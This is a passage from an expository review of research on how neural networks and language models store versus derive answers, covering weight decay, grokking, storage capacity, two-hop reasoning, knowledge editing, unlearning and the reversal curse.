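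When normalization cancels the effect of a set of weights' overall size, a training step of a given size changes the direction of small weights more than that of large ones. By keeping weights small, weight decay therefore also affects how fast the network learns. An experiment comparing language models with and without weight decay would change both weight size and learning speed, so a difference in memorization could come from either.

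### Leftovers that show only on unfamiliar inputs

Remnants of early training can be almost undetectable on familiar inputs and still affect how a model handles unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found signs of this in transformers that classified strings of brackets. A model could classify the training strings equally well by checking whether each string had as many opening brackets as closing ones or by checking whether the brackets nested properly. The researchers trained 270 models, all of which reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings like those in training, and then tested them on strings where the two rules disagree.

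Most models followed one rule or the other, but a few appeared to accept any string that began with an opening bracket. For the string ")(", counting gives "yes" because there is one bracket of each kind, while this much cruder test gives "no". These few models can't have been relying on the cruder test for familiar strings, because it is wrong for half of the strings they should reject.

Li and colleagues suggest that the crude test comes from a "vestigial circuit", a mechanism that was useful early in training and the model later learned to suppress, but only on familiar strings. Two observations support this. The crude test controlled the answers only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, while every one-layer model trained with decay used the counting rule. Also, some of the models that ended up counting had earlier gone through periods when their answers to the unfamiliar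 strings matched the crude test.

But they didn't find the circuit itself, so it remains a hypothesis. Weight decay may have made a difference by changing which solution the models found early on, rather than by simply shrinking weights. Their strongest setting was a decay of 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.0001. If decay works as it does in AdamW, a weight that the gradient no longer maintained would still have 37% of its size after a million steps at that setting.

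The crude test is also a partial rule that applies to every string, so it can determine the network's output on unfamiliar strings, which a lookup for one training string could not do. These results are therefore more relevant to the view that networks consist of many partial rules. They suggest that weight decay can affect which of those rules a network uses outside its training data.

A network can lose connections late in training because its general rule is becoming more compact, not because it is losing old memories or heuristics. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that learned to find shortest paths through a graph. After about 1,000 passes through the data, it worked on much larger graphs than it had trained on. Its circuit kept shrinking until, at around pass 3,000, the ten connections that eventually remained could do the job alone. The connections that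 training removed had been a necessary part of the rule earlier on.

Weight decay penalizes the square of each weight, but He and colleagues penalized its absolute size. Varma and colleagues' theorem also covers this penalty. The less efficient of two equivalent circuits then drops to zero whenever κ is at least 1, so removal should be more common than under weight decay.

### Generalizing without weight decay

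Networks can learn a general rule without weight decay, as Doshi and colleagues' first network did. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) studied a different case, in which one network helps train another. They first trained a small transformer to add and subtract modulo 113 by rule. They then trained a second network on the same operations modulo 107, using both the correct answers and the first network's output probabilities.

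When trained on 30% of the examples without weight decay, a network with no teacher didn't generalize in 15,000 passes. A network with a teacher generalized quickly while its parameter norm kept growing. Teaching also worked with 20% of the examples, which is too few for a network to generalize without a teacher. Singh and colleagues conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling parameter norm is necessary for grokking.

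That is a fair conclusion about learning the rule, but it leaves open what happens to the stored answers. The rule can override them just by growing stronger. Suppose that, on an unseen sum, a network's leftover lookups give a wrong answer a score of 3. Once the rule gives the right answer a score of 10, the network gets the sum right, even if the lookups are as strong as ever. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy and parameter norm, which would look the same whether or not the stored answers were gone.

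Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may also have a built-in tendency to favour efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it. This would explain why generalization usually takes longer with weaker decay but can still happen with none. If the tendency exists, it might also weaken redundant lookups, but none of these studies measured that.

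Without weight decay, a network may also lose its ability to generalize. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Its accuracy on new images peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50%, while its accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. They call this anti-grokking. Unlike in ungrokking, the training data stayed the same. With a weight decay of 0.01, the fall was much smaller.

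Prakash and Martin describe the fall as a return to chance, but accuracy stayed above the 10% expected by chance for ten digits, so the network must have kept some of what it had learned. They think it had begun to memorize particular images. When accuracy was at its best, the strongest pattern in the network's first layer was a smooth ring. After the fall, the strongest pattern looked like individual digits, one of them resembling an 8. This suggests memorization, but they didn't show that removing the pattern restored accuracy. A small transformer they trained on modular addition eventually collapsed too, which they attribute to forgetting the rule.

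If they are right about the digits, a network without weight decay can add stored answers long after it has learned to generalize. Weight decay would then matter for preventing new stored answers as well as for removing old ones.

### From small networks to language models

The decay-time calculation suggests that training a typical language model takes long enough for weight decay to weaken an unused lookup considerably, but not always long enough to erase it. Text seen later in training may also rebuild the lookup. An unsupported weight takes 23,000 steps to halve, and a common fact can reappear many times in that period. Each appearance pushes the model slightly towards the right answer, unless it already predicts that answer with certainty. A rare fact reappears only after long gaps, and weight decay shrinks the weights that store it at every step in between.

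If redundant lookups have their own weights, how often an answer comes up would therefore help determine whether its lookup survives, even among answers the model can derive equally well. Lookups for common answers would settle at a higher strength, as Alegre and Gordon's reaction-time data suggest for common regular verbs in people. If the lookups instead share weights with computations the model uses all the time, weight decay would have less effect on all of them, common or rare.

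Another group, also led by a researcher named Singh, trained transformers that could get an answer either by using examples in the prompt or by recalling it from their weights. Without weight decay, the models first learned to use the prompt and later switched to recall, but with weight decay they kept using the prompt. Varma and colleagues suspect that circuit efficiency explains this, since reading the prompt is a general method that works for any examples, while recall needs a separate entry for each answer.

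That result supports the idea that weight decay favours general methods in models closer to those that process language. But it concerns only which method a model uses when the two compete. A model that answers from the prompt may still have the stored answer in its weights. To find out, researchers would have to remove the examples from the prompt and check whether the model could still recall the answer.

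## How model size, data and the cost of deriving affect what is stored

A larger model has more room for stored answers, so it might keep more of them after learning a rule that makes them redundant. It may also learn better rules, which make stored answers less useful. Researchers have often measured how memorization changes with model size, but mostly with facts or random labels that no rule could supply. Those measurements show how much room a model has for redundant answers. Whether it keeps them probably depends more on how reliably it can derive them than on how much room it has.

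### How much a model can store

Estimates of capacity range from just under one bit per weight to about four. The 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found with random strings is near the top. When they gave every weight 32 binary digits instead of 16, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the number format isn't the main limit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits using invented biographies, in which they picked each person's birth date, university and employer at random. The figure was nearly the same for models of many shapes, as long as each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, it fell to 1 bit.

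Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that, at 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Picking one state capital out of 50 takes 5.6 bits, so a shortcut from Dallas to Austin would need about three weights, plus whatever the model uses to recognize the question. If a large model has no shortcut for a common question, lack of space is unlikely to be the reason.

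A model couldn't store a shortcut for every question. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it has one bit of storage for about every 520 tokens. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Combining those facts would yield far more answers than there are facts.

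In Morris and colleagues' experiments, predictions of unseen text got worse as the training set approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to share information between passages. But limited capacity restricts only the total amount stored, so a model could drop rare details and still keep memorized answers to common questions.

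Allen-Zhu and Li found that models still store common facts when other data competes for capacity. They mixed seven tokens of junk into the training data for every useful token. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model stored about a twentieth of what it had stored from 100 appearances without junk. With 1,000 appearances, it stored about three-quarters of that no-junk amount. No rule could derive these facts, so storing one lowered the loss by the full amount. Storing an answer the model could already derive would lower the loss by less, even for an equally common question, so competition for capacity should displace it sooner.

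### Room for a rule and its exceptions

In Farné and colleagues' Rules-and-Facts model, coin flips set a fraction ε of the +1 and −1 labels, and a hidden rule sets the rest. The mathematics shows how flexible models could learn the rule and still recall the random labels.

These models, called kernel methods, score a point by comparing it with every training point and adding up the results, each with its own learned weight. Farné and colleagues prove that, with many dimensions, only two properties of the comparison matter, so one can write it as

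similarity = a × ρ + b × ρ²

Here ρ is 1 between a point and itself and close to 0 between two different random points. In 1,000 dimensions, the latter value is typically about 0.03 in size, so ρ² is about 0.001. The a terms add up over all the training points to a single dividing surface, which is the form the hidden rule takes. The b term is close to zero unless the input is one of the training points, so it works as a lookup.

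Training minimizes squared error plus a penalty of strength λ, which does the job of weight decay. It follows from their formulas that the lookup for a training point contributes

b ÷ (b + λ) × (label − rule's score)

Suppose the rule gives a point −0.7 and the coin flip gave it +1, a gap of 1.7. With no penalty, the lookup supplies the whole 1.7 and the model recalls the label exactly. If λ equals b, the lookup supplies 0.85, for a total of 0.15, which still has the right sign. If λ is four times b, it supplies only 0.34, and the total of −0.36 means that the model has forgotten the label. (A larger λ would change the rule's score as well, which this example ignores.)

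A penalty can nevertheless help the model on new points, because it keeps the rule from fitting the coin flips. The lookups have the same effect, since they absorb labels that would otherwise distort the rule. In the formulas, the rule depends on b and λ only through their sum. When ε is 0.1, the best sum is about 0.94 × a. A model whose b is already that large needs no penalty, so it recalls every coin flip and also has the lowest error on new points that any of these models can reach with squared error. In one setting that error was 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best possible method. A model with a smaller b needs a penalty to do as well on new points, which reduces its recall. A model with a larger b recalls everything but learns the rule less well.

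Farné and colleagues' error measures leave out redundant lookups, but the formula includes them because it applies to every training point. If the rule gives 0.7 to a point that it correctly labels +1, an unpenalized model stores the remaining 0.3. If the rule gives 1.4, the model stores −0.4. The model therefore stores entries even for answers that the rule already gets right, though some of these entries cancel part of the rule's score, because squared error counts overshooting as error.

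The result depends on the loss. Farné and colleagues also used hinge loss, which is zero once a score is on the correct side by at least 1. With that loss, the model stores no entry for a point that the rule alone puts on the correct side by more than 1. The usual loss for language models, which always falls a little further as the correct answer's score rises, lies somewhere between the two losses they used.

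Farné and colleagues tested networks that learn their own features, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They labeled cats +1 and dogs −1, and gave random labels to 1,228 automobiles in a training set of 6,144 images. They trained the networks without a penalty, froze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer with penalties of many strengths. With random features, the network failed to reproduce a substantial share of the automobile labels at the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs. With the features of a trained four-layer network, it still reproduced all of them at the best penalty. A trained two-layer network with about as many weights gave a result between these two.

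A capable network can therefore learn a rule well without losing its facts. But the test was fairly easy, because the rule for telling cats from dogs doesn't apply to automobiles, so the network could treat automobiles as a separate group. Nobody checked whether it had also stored the labels of individual cats and dogs.

### Larger models memorize more, and faster

In 2022, Kushal Tirumala and colleagues reported that larger language models memorize their training text faster. At about the same time, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that larger models also reproduce more of it word for word. Morris and colleagues have since confirmed that models with more weights memorize more of a given dataset. They also showed that the amount of text a model reproduces is a poor measure of how much it has stored.

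Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their training text, gave models the first half of a 64-token passage and checked whether they continued it exactly. Models trained on very little text could recite all of it. As the training set grew, the share of passages recited fell, but it levelled off above zero, close to the share for passages the models had never seen. Morris and colleagues conclude that every successful recitation at that point came from generalization. Ordinary training text contains duplicates, and a model may well store a passage that appears hundreds of times. But a large model that recites a predictable passage may be deriving it.

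Song and Ye explain the speed of memorization by how full a model is. On random labels, their small transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight, and the time they took was roughly

passes needed to memorize = 12 × exp(11.1 × share of capacity used)

A model would need about 3,100 passes to memorize a dataset that fills half of its capacity. A model twice the size, with only a quarter of its capacity filled by the same dataset, would need about 190. Larger networks also learned the rule for modular division sooner, but memorization time fell more steeply with size, which is why only the larger networks grokked. Across ten versions of the task, grokking usually began in networks about a third smaller than the size at which memorizing and learning the rule took equally long.

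So a larger network can have more lookups to get rid of once it has the rule. A larger task has the opposite effect. Song and Ye's fitted curves imply that, for division modulo numbers above about 168, no size of network would consistently memorize before it generalized. When they tested larger numbers, a few sizes still did so at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

A model can also start storing examples after it has learned the rule. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, invented a language of 60 words in six categories, with a grammar that fixes the order of the categories but not the choice of words. A six-word string has 35.4 bits of uncertainty if every word is guessed at random, and 20.9 bits if the grammar is known perfectly. A model can get below 20.9 bits only by knowing which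 strings were in its training data. Three small transformers all approached 20.9 bits early in training, on both training strings and new ones. The smallest stayed there for a million steps. The two larger ones fell below it on training strings and got worse on new ones, and the effect was stronger in the largest.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott present this as evidence against Morris and colleagues' view that models generalize only once their capacity is full. But Morris and colleagues mainly compared separate models, while Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott followed single models through training. In this experiment, at least, the larger models ended up storing more examples of a pattern they had already learned, which supports the idea that models memorize more when they have more room to store examples.

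The grammar doesn't determine which of its many possible strings occurred in training, so storing those strings lowers the training loss. A stored answer to 100 + 50 would be redundant, by contrast, and modular addition leaves nothing uncertain once a network has learned the rule. Ordinary text is more like the invented language. Grammar and general knowledge usually narrow down the next word without determining it, so a model can gain from storing a sentence that its rules fully permit.

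### When an answer repays its storage

A model's size affects how much of its capacity a stored answer takes up, but the computation needed to derive the answer also matters. Looking up an answer can take a single step, while deriving it takes several in a fixed order, because the layer that retrieves the second fact has to come after the one that retrieves the first. If a question comes up often enough, storing its answer could be worth the space.

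Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, work out how often is enough, for a database that can either store an answer or derive it from its facts each time. Let ρ be the price of storing one bit, measured in derivation steps. Then

cost per use if stored = (ρ × bits stored + steps to derive it once) ÷ number of uses + cost of one lookup

cost per use if derived = number of steps

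Suppose an answer takes 24 steps to derive from a database of 1,000 facts. Each step has to specify which fact or earlier result it uses, one of up to 1,024 items, which takes 10 bits. If the answer has no shorter description than its derivation, storing it takes 240 bits. With ρ = 3, those bits are equivalent to 720 steps, and deriving the answer once to store it takes another 24. If a lookup takes one step, storing the answer takes less in total than deriving it every time, starting at the 33rd use.

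In general, this critical frequency grows in proportion to ρ × log(facts + steps), which is 30 in the example. The length of the derivation has little effect, because an answer that takes twice as many steps also takes about twice as many bits to store. This holds only for answers that have no shorter description. Short answers with long derivations are the best candidates for storage. If an answer took 24 steps to derive but only 6 bits to store, then by the same formulas it would be better to store it from the second use.

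This calculation assumes an ideal designer who knows what resources each option uses and chooses the one that uses fewer, but gradient descent doesn't make that comparison. A standard transformer runs every layer on every question, so a lookup saves no computation, and the usual training loss doesn't penalize extra steps. Training should still favour a lookup when a question is common and its derivation is unreliable. By this reasoning, a larger model has more room to store answers, which favours lookups, but it may also derive answers more reliably, which makes lookups less useful.

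### Learning to chain two facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch and controlled how many derivable answers it saw. Their invented world had 2,000 entities with 20 links each, giving 40,000 single facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle". Two such facts combine into a two-hop fact, such as the year Barack's wife was born. They set aside 5% of the single facts and built two-hop facts from the rest. The training data contained all the single facts and a random sample of the two-hop facts, 7.2 for each single fact used to build them.

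A model that memorized every fact would have to store about 314,000 items, while one that derived the two-hop facts would need at most 80,000. That is twice the number of single facts, because a transformer can't go back to an earlier layer for its second step and so has to hold one copy of the single facts in its lower layers and another in its upper layers.

After 14,000 steps, the model had memorized over 99% of the training facts, but it had never answered more than 9.2% of unseen two-hop questions correctly. Its accuracy on those questions approached 100% only after about 50 times as many steps. Wang, Yue and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from slightly different questions. They found that the layers up to the fifth retrieve the middle entity, which links the two facts, and that the later layers use it to retrieve the final answer.

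The need for a second copy explains why the model got every two-hop question about the set-aside facts wrong, even after two million steps. It had learned these facts individually, but they never appeared in a two-hop fact during training, so training didn't require the model to store them in the upper layers. This model uses its duplicate facts to derive answers, so they aren't redundant lookups, although a search for multiple copies of a fact would find them.

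Wang, Yue and colleagues think the derivation replaced the two-hop lookups because it was more efficient, as in Varma and colleagues' account of modular addition. But unlike in modular addition, the amount of training data didn't matter. The delay before generalization stayed about the same when the number of entities changed but the ratio of two-hop facts to single facts stayed at 9 to 1. The derivation here has to store facts, which the rule for addition does not, so adding entities makes both solutions larger. Raising the ratio did help, and at 18 to 1 the model answered 96.7% of unseen questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Larger models needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

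This is good evidence that derivation took over, but it doesn't show that the old lookups disappeared. Changing the middle entity rarely affected the final answer before grokking but often did afterwards. A lookup strong enough to decide the answer by itself would have kept the answer from changing, but a weaker one could have survived. Weight decay also favoured removing the lookups, since at a constant learning rate it would shrink a weight that the training loss didn't maintain to about 0.1% of its size over these runs.

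The early lookups may not have been as separate from the derivation as this account suggests. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers that use the same weights in several layers followed the same path before and after grokking on questions built from familiar combinations of facts. In these models, grokking consisted of bringing memorized facts into a structure that already existed. The architectures differ, so both accounts could be correct.

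### Counting the copies by size

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used capacity itself to find out how a model answers. If a model stores about 2 bits per weight, the smallest model that can answer a set of questions indicates how much it had to store. Their invented people had 17 relations to one another, such as "mother" and "boss". For 1,000 people, answering every two-hop question about these relations would take roughly this much storage:

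| Method | Items stored | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A separate answer to each question | 289,000 | 2.9 million |
| Two copies of each fact | 34,000 | 340,000 |
| One copy of each fact, used twice | 17,000 | 170,000 |

At 2 bits per weight, the first method would need about 1.4 million weights and the second about 170,000. Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million weights on worlds of up to 250,000 people. When the models had to answer immediately, their capacity fitted the two-copy method best. When they wrote out the middle step before answering, their capacity was consistent with one copy, as expected, because a model that has written down "Mary" can start again from its first layer. The models also failed on held-out questions in the pattern two copies would produce.

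The capacity argument is indirect. For single facts, Johnston and colleagues measured about 1.6 bits per weight instead of 2, and they acknowledge that they were testing the capacity figure and the method of answering together. They also couldn't find the middle entity by reading the models' internal activity.

Johnston and colleagues found that, with suitable datasets, they could get very small models stuck memorizing each two-hop answer separately, although the models would have performed better by chaining facts. So limited capacity doesn't always lead a model to learn a rule, possibly because a model that has learned the single facts poorly has little to derive answers from. As one explanation for the shape of their capacity curves, they also suggest that models may use part of their capacity for memorizing, and that this part may grow as the models approach perfect performance on the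 training data. They did not test this separately. If it is right, a model with spare capacity would keep some stored answers even after it had learned to chain facts.

Language models probably see far fewer two-hop facts for each single fact than these small models did. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) treats this ratio as varying between relations. In its account, a model can learn to chain facts through relations that have enough multi-step examples in training, but never learns to do so through the others. One model could, for example, derive answers about capitals, which might make its stored answers about them redundant, but still rely on stored answers about employers.

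### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

Researchers can rule out stored answers by asking about invented facts whose combination never appears in the training text. In a test of this type from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), the model failed to combine two facts without writing out its reasoning.

The order of the layers may be one reason the model couldn't combine the facts, since a model can't use a fact from its fifth layer after retrieving another from its twentieth. If that were the only reason, though, the facts would be in the right order about half the time and accuracy should be around 50%. Another experiment forced the right order by training only earlier layers on the first fact and only later layers on the second, then training all layers on examples of two-hop questions. The model still couldn't combine the facts, presumably because the earlier layers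 must also output the middle entity in a form that the later layers can use to find the second fact.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of the series that includes Allen-Zhu and Li's capacity study, reports a simple test in which models trained on general text have to follow a link and then retrieve a birth year. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did better, reaching about 50%. A model would get that score if it managed both steps on a quarter of the questions and guessed on the rest. Changing the wording, the answer format or the type of two-hop question made little difference, and none of the alternative architectures in the study was reliable either.

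Llama 3 8B, which has about as many weights, answered 59% of the two-hop questions in Liu and colleagues' study when it had learned both facts. The scores aren't directly comparable, because that test had no fixed set of three options and the model had trained on much more text. Some of its correct answers may have been stored rather than derived. Its training text may also have repeated real facts in so many contexts that the model held copies in both lower and upper layers, which would let it derive more answers.

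If models of this size can chain facts on only a minority of questions, many of their stored two-hop answers aren't redundant, because the models couldn't reliably derive them. The improvement at 8 billion weights suggests that larger models will derive more of these answers. Stored answers that smaller models need would then be redundant in larger ones, which also have the most room to keep them.

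## Does changing a source fact change the answers derived from it?

Suppose a language model has learned that Marta lives in Lyon, and researchers alter its weights so that it outputs Osaka as her city instead. They then ask which country she lives in and which currency people use there. A model that derives both answers from the city should now output Japan and the yen. If it had also stored "euro" as the answer to the currency question, it could still output "euro".

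The result can be ambiguous, though. The training data may have included "Marta lives in France" more often than the name of her city. The model would then have stored the country as a separate fact, and it could still derive "euro" from France without having stored her currency.

| Country given | Currency given | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yen | The model derives both answers, though weaker lookups may remain |
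| France | Euro | The edit was too shallow, or the model had stored the country separately |
| Japan | Euro | The model had stored the currency, or it still uses the old country when asked about currency |
| Another country | Another currency | The edit damaged the model |

### The first tests of edited models

If an edit to a language model moves the footballer Lionel Messi to a new team, the league he plays in may have to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) called such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, and built RippleEdits, a test set of several thousand edits, to measure them. They counted only edits that the model could repeat, and only follow-up questions that it had answered correctly before the edit.

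ROME, one of the editing methods, rewrites weights in a single layer so that a particular subject leads to a new answer. After these edits, GPT-2 correctly answered 38% of questions that combined the edited fact with a fact about the new answer, as the currency question does. Cohen and colleagues sampled 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME and found that the models gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, the models gave some other wrong answer or completed the sentence with something like "unknown".

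The researchers also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights, then scored 92% on the same kind of questions about well-known subjects, compared with 29% after ROME. Any lookups for the old answers were still in its weights, but on most of these questions they were too weak to override the fact in the prompt.

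Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested models on questions that require combining two to four facts. Their main model, GPT-J, could recall each fact separately and answered 40.5% of these questions correctly before editing. After editing with ROME, it recalled 88% of the new facts but gave the correct new answer to only 7.4% of the questions. MEMIT, a related method that spreads the change over several layers, raised recall of the new facts to 96%, but the model still answered only 7.0% of the questions correctly. Letting the model write out its reasoning after a ROME edit raised that score to 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code new facts without integrating them into the model's other knowledge.

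### Old answers that survive

In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the MQuAKE questions to look for stored answers. They counted how often GPT-J or Llama 2 7B got every separate fact right after the edits but still gave the old answer to the full question. Depending on the model and editing method, this happened for 15% to 24% of the chains of facts with at least one of three wordings of the question, and for 9% to 12% with all three.

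Ju and colleagues attribute these cases to shortcuts that the models learned in their original training. The models kept giving the old answer more often when the chain's first subject and final answer frequently appeared in the same paragraph of Wikipedia. One such pair is Fanta and Atlanta, where the drink's manufacturer has its headquarters.

Lookups would produce this pattern, but so would other things that correlate with frequency. After being edited with ROME, Llama 2 still gave the old answer for 32% of chains whose ends appear together more than ten times, compared with 24% of all chains. But it also gave the correct new answer more often for these chains (18% compared with 12%). The model may be better at answering these questions in general, so that it gives more old answers where the edit was too weak and more new ones where the edit worked.

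Ju and colleagues also set to zero the neurons that mattered most to the full questions. For the frequent pairs in the same model, the share of chains with a surviving old answer fell from 32% to 25%, but the share with a correct new answer rose only from 17.7% to 19.2%. The neurons may have held shortcuts, as the researchers believe, or belonged to the last step of the derivation, which promotes the old answer whenever the model still uses the old fact.

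### Edits that change what a model says but not what it uses

A model can keep giving an old answer it never memorized if the edit teaches it to state the new fact but leaves the old fact in use elsewhere. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found strong evidence of this in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. In a typical case, the edit changes a person's country of citizenship, and the question asks for the new country's head of state. After ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact and paraphrases of it), the models could state the new fact at least 97% of the time. But they answered only 30% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% of the same questions about the original facts.

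Shi then examined the models' internal activity at the phrase that stands for the middle step, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. Shi compared this with the activity that each country's name produces in a neutral sentence. In Qwen2.5-7B, late in the layers where the model uses the middle step, the activity resembled the new country's more than the old one's in 23% of questions before the edit and only 38% after fine-tuning. In most cases, the model could output "Japan" but still used the old country as the middle step.

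Replacing only the activity at that phrase with the activity for the new country raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method. Shi also added a training term that pulls the phrase's activity towards the activity for the new country during the edit. The three models then answered 62% to 71% of the two-step questions correctly, more than with their original facts. If strong lookups had protected many of the old answers, the models should have scored lower with the edited facts than with the originals.

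This doesn't rule out lookups for some of the questions. Shi also applied a stricter score that rejects any response that mentions the old answer or the middle step. Qwen's result fell from 71% to 50%, but the stricter score doesn't distinguish responses that repeat the old answer from those that only name the country before giving its head of state.

The position of the edited fact in the chain matters too. Fine-tuning did well when that fact came last, with 81% to 89% correct. In those questions the answer is the word the model has just learned to produce, so it could succeed without much derivation. The same concern applies to RippleEdits questions whose answer appears in the edited fact, which *PropMEND* (2025) counts.

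AlphaEdit, a method that changes early layers in a similar way to ROME, had the opposite weakness. It scored 46% to 53% when the edited fact came first, but only 2% to 12% when the model had to reach the edited subject through another fact. This large difference between editing methods suggests that many failures result from where in the network the edit is made. Elhelo and colleagues found that models store a fact separately for different types of question, so an edit might also miss the copy that a derivation uses.

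Even a check of the source fact can make an edit look more successful than it is if it uses only one type of question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models can give the new answer when asked for the fact but accept both the old and the new answer as correct when asked to verify them.

### Implanting a fact with thousands of documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a much more thorough edit. They used another model to write 40,000 documents that take a false claim for granted, such as news articles and textbook passages that say people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried AlphaEdit and prompts designed to convince the model.

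Researchers tested whether the false claim affected other answers by having the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets. After training on the documents, the model usually gave answers that fitted the claim, except when the claim was blatantly false. Prompting did about as well, but the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged. The model trained on documents mostly kept to it, even after researchers said that its training had included something false. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout.

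So a thorough edit can change answers several steps away from the fact. However, Slocum and colleagues based the training documents on detailed descriptions of a world in which the claim is true, including some of its consequences. Training could therefore have taught the model new answers directly, as well as the new source fact. To show that the model derived the answers they test, researchers would have to check that those answers never appeared in the documents.

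The old knowledge didn't always disappear either. Qwen3 32B, trained in the same way, sometimes noted in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice before settling on 450°F. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. This may be because the model still stored consequences of the real law, or because it still stored the law itself.

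The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from implanted false ones. The classifiers identified most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. A later study, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), trained models on documents to make them accept whatever facts a prompt lists. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models abandoned the facts more readily under sustained challenge than models trained directly on documents about those facts.

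### Deleting the answer and keeping its sources

Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, raises the reverse question of whether a model can derive a deleted answer again from its source facts. Suppose a model knows that Ana and Luis are siblings and that Rosa is the mother of both. If researchers delete only the sibling fact, the model may be able to work it out again from the facts about Rosa. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of deletion superficial unlearning. Deep unlearning requires that no combination of the remaining facts implies the deleted one.

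*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) likewise warns that a model can stop giving a fact in answer to direct questions but still be able to reconstruct it from related facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes deep unlearning as the opposite of editing a chain. Deep unlearning starts from a consequence and looks for the premises that must be removed, while an editor changes a premise and checks its consequences.

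If a model can still derive an answer after its stored copy is deleted, the stored copy was redundant. The standard measure of deep unlearning applies logical rules to the list of facts that remain in the model, so it measures what someone could deduce from them. The model itself may be unable to make the deduction, at least without writing out its reasoning, so the measure doesn't establish that the stored copy was redundant.

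An answer may also return because unlearning suppressed it without removing it. This could happen with methods that only train the model to give the answer a lower probability. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily a stored answer can become accessible again. Qwen2.5-1.5B memorized invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol, then answered ordinary questions about them with 36% accuracy. After one more pass of training on 50 of the 100 pairs for each relation, put into ordinary wording, accuracy on the pairs left out of that pass rose to 76%.

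Researchers could distinguish a rebuilt answer from a suppressed one by combining the two tests. After deleting the sibling fact, they could change Luis's mother to someone else. The model should then stop calling Ana and Luis siblings if it had been deriving the answer, but not if it had been retrieving the suppressed one.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Models can't derive some answers that seem to follow from what they have learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, named a failure in which a model learns that A is B but can't answer who B is. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes their experiment, in which they trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the prompt gave the description and asked for the name, the correct name was no more likely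 than a random one.

The model had therefore stored a link from the name to the description, but it had no link back and no rule for reversing the first. If another model can answer in both directions, it may have learned each link separately from text that states the fact both ways. Editing one link could then leave the other unchanged. If the model can't reverse facts, the unchanged link wouldn't be redundant, because the model couldn't derive it from the other.

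Whether a model can answer reversed questions depends on how it is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, got about 80% of one set of reversed questions right, while Llama got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the problem persists even with trillions of words of training text, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Adding reversed text to the training, with names kept intact, greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

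These results suggest that scale alone won't remove the problem for rare facts, but they come from 2023 and 2024 and don't show how often the newest models fail. A current model that writes out its reasoning might work around the problem by listing possible names and checking each one in the direction in which it stored the fact.

### A changed answer can hide a lookup

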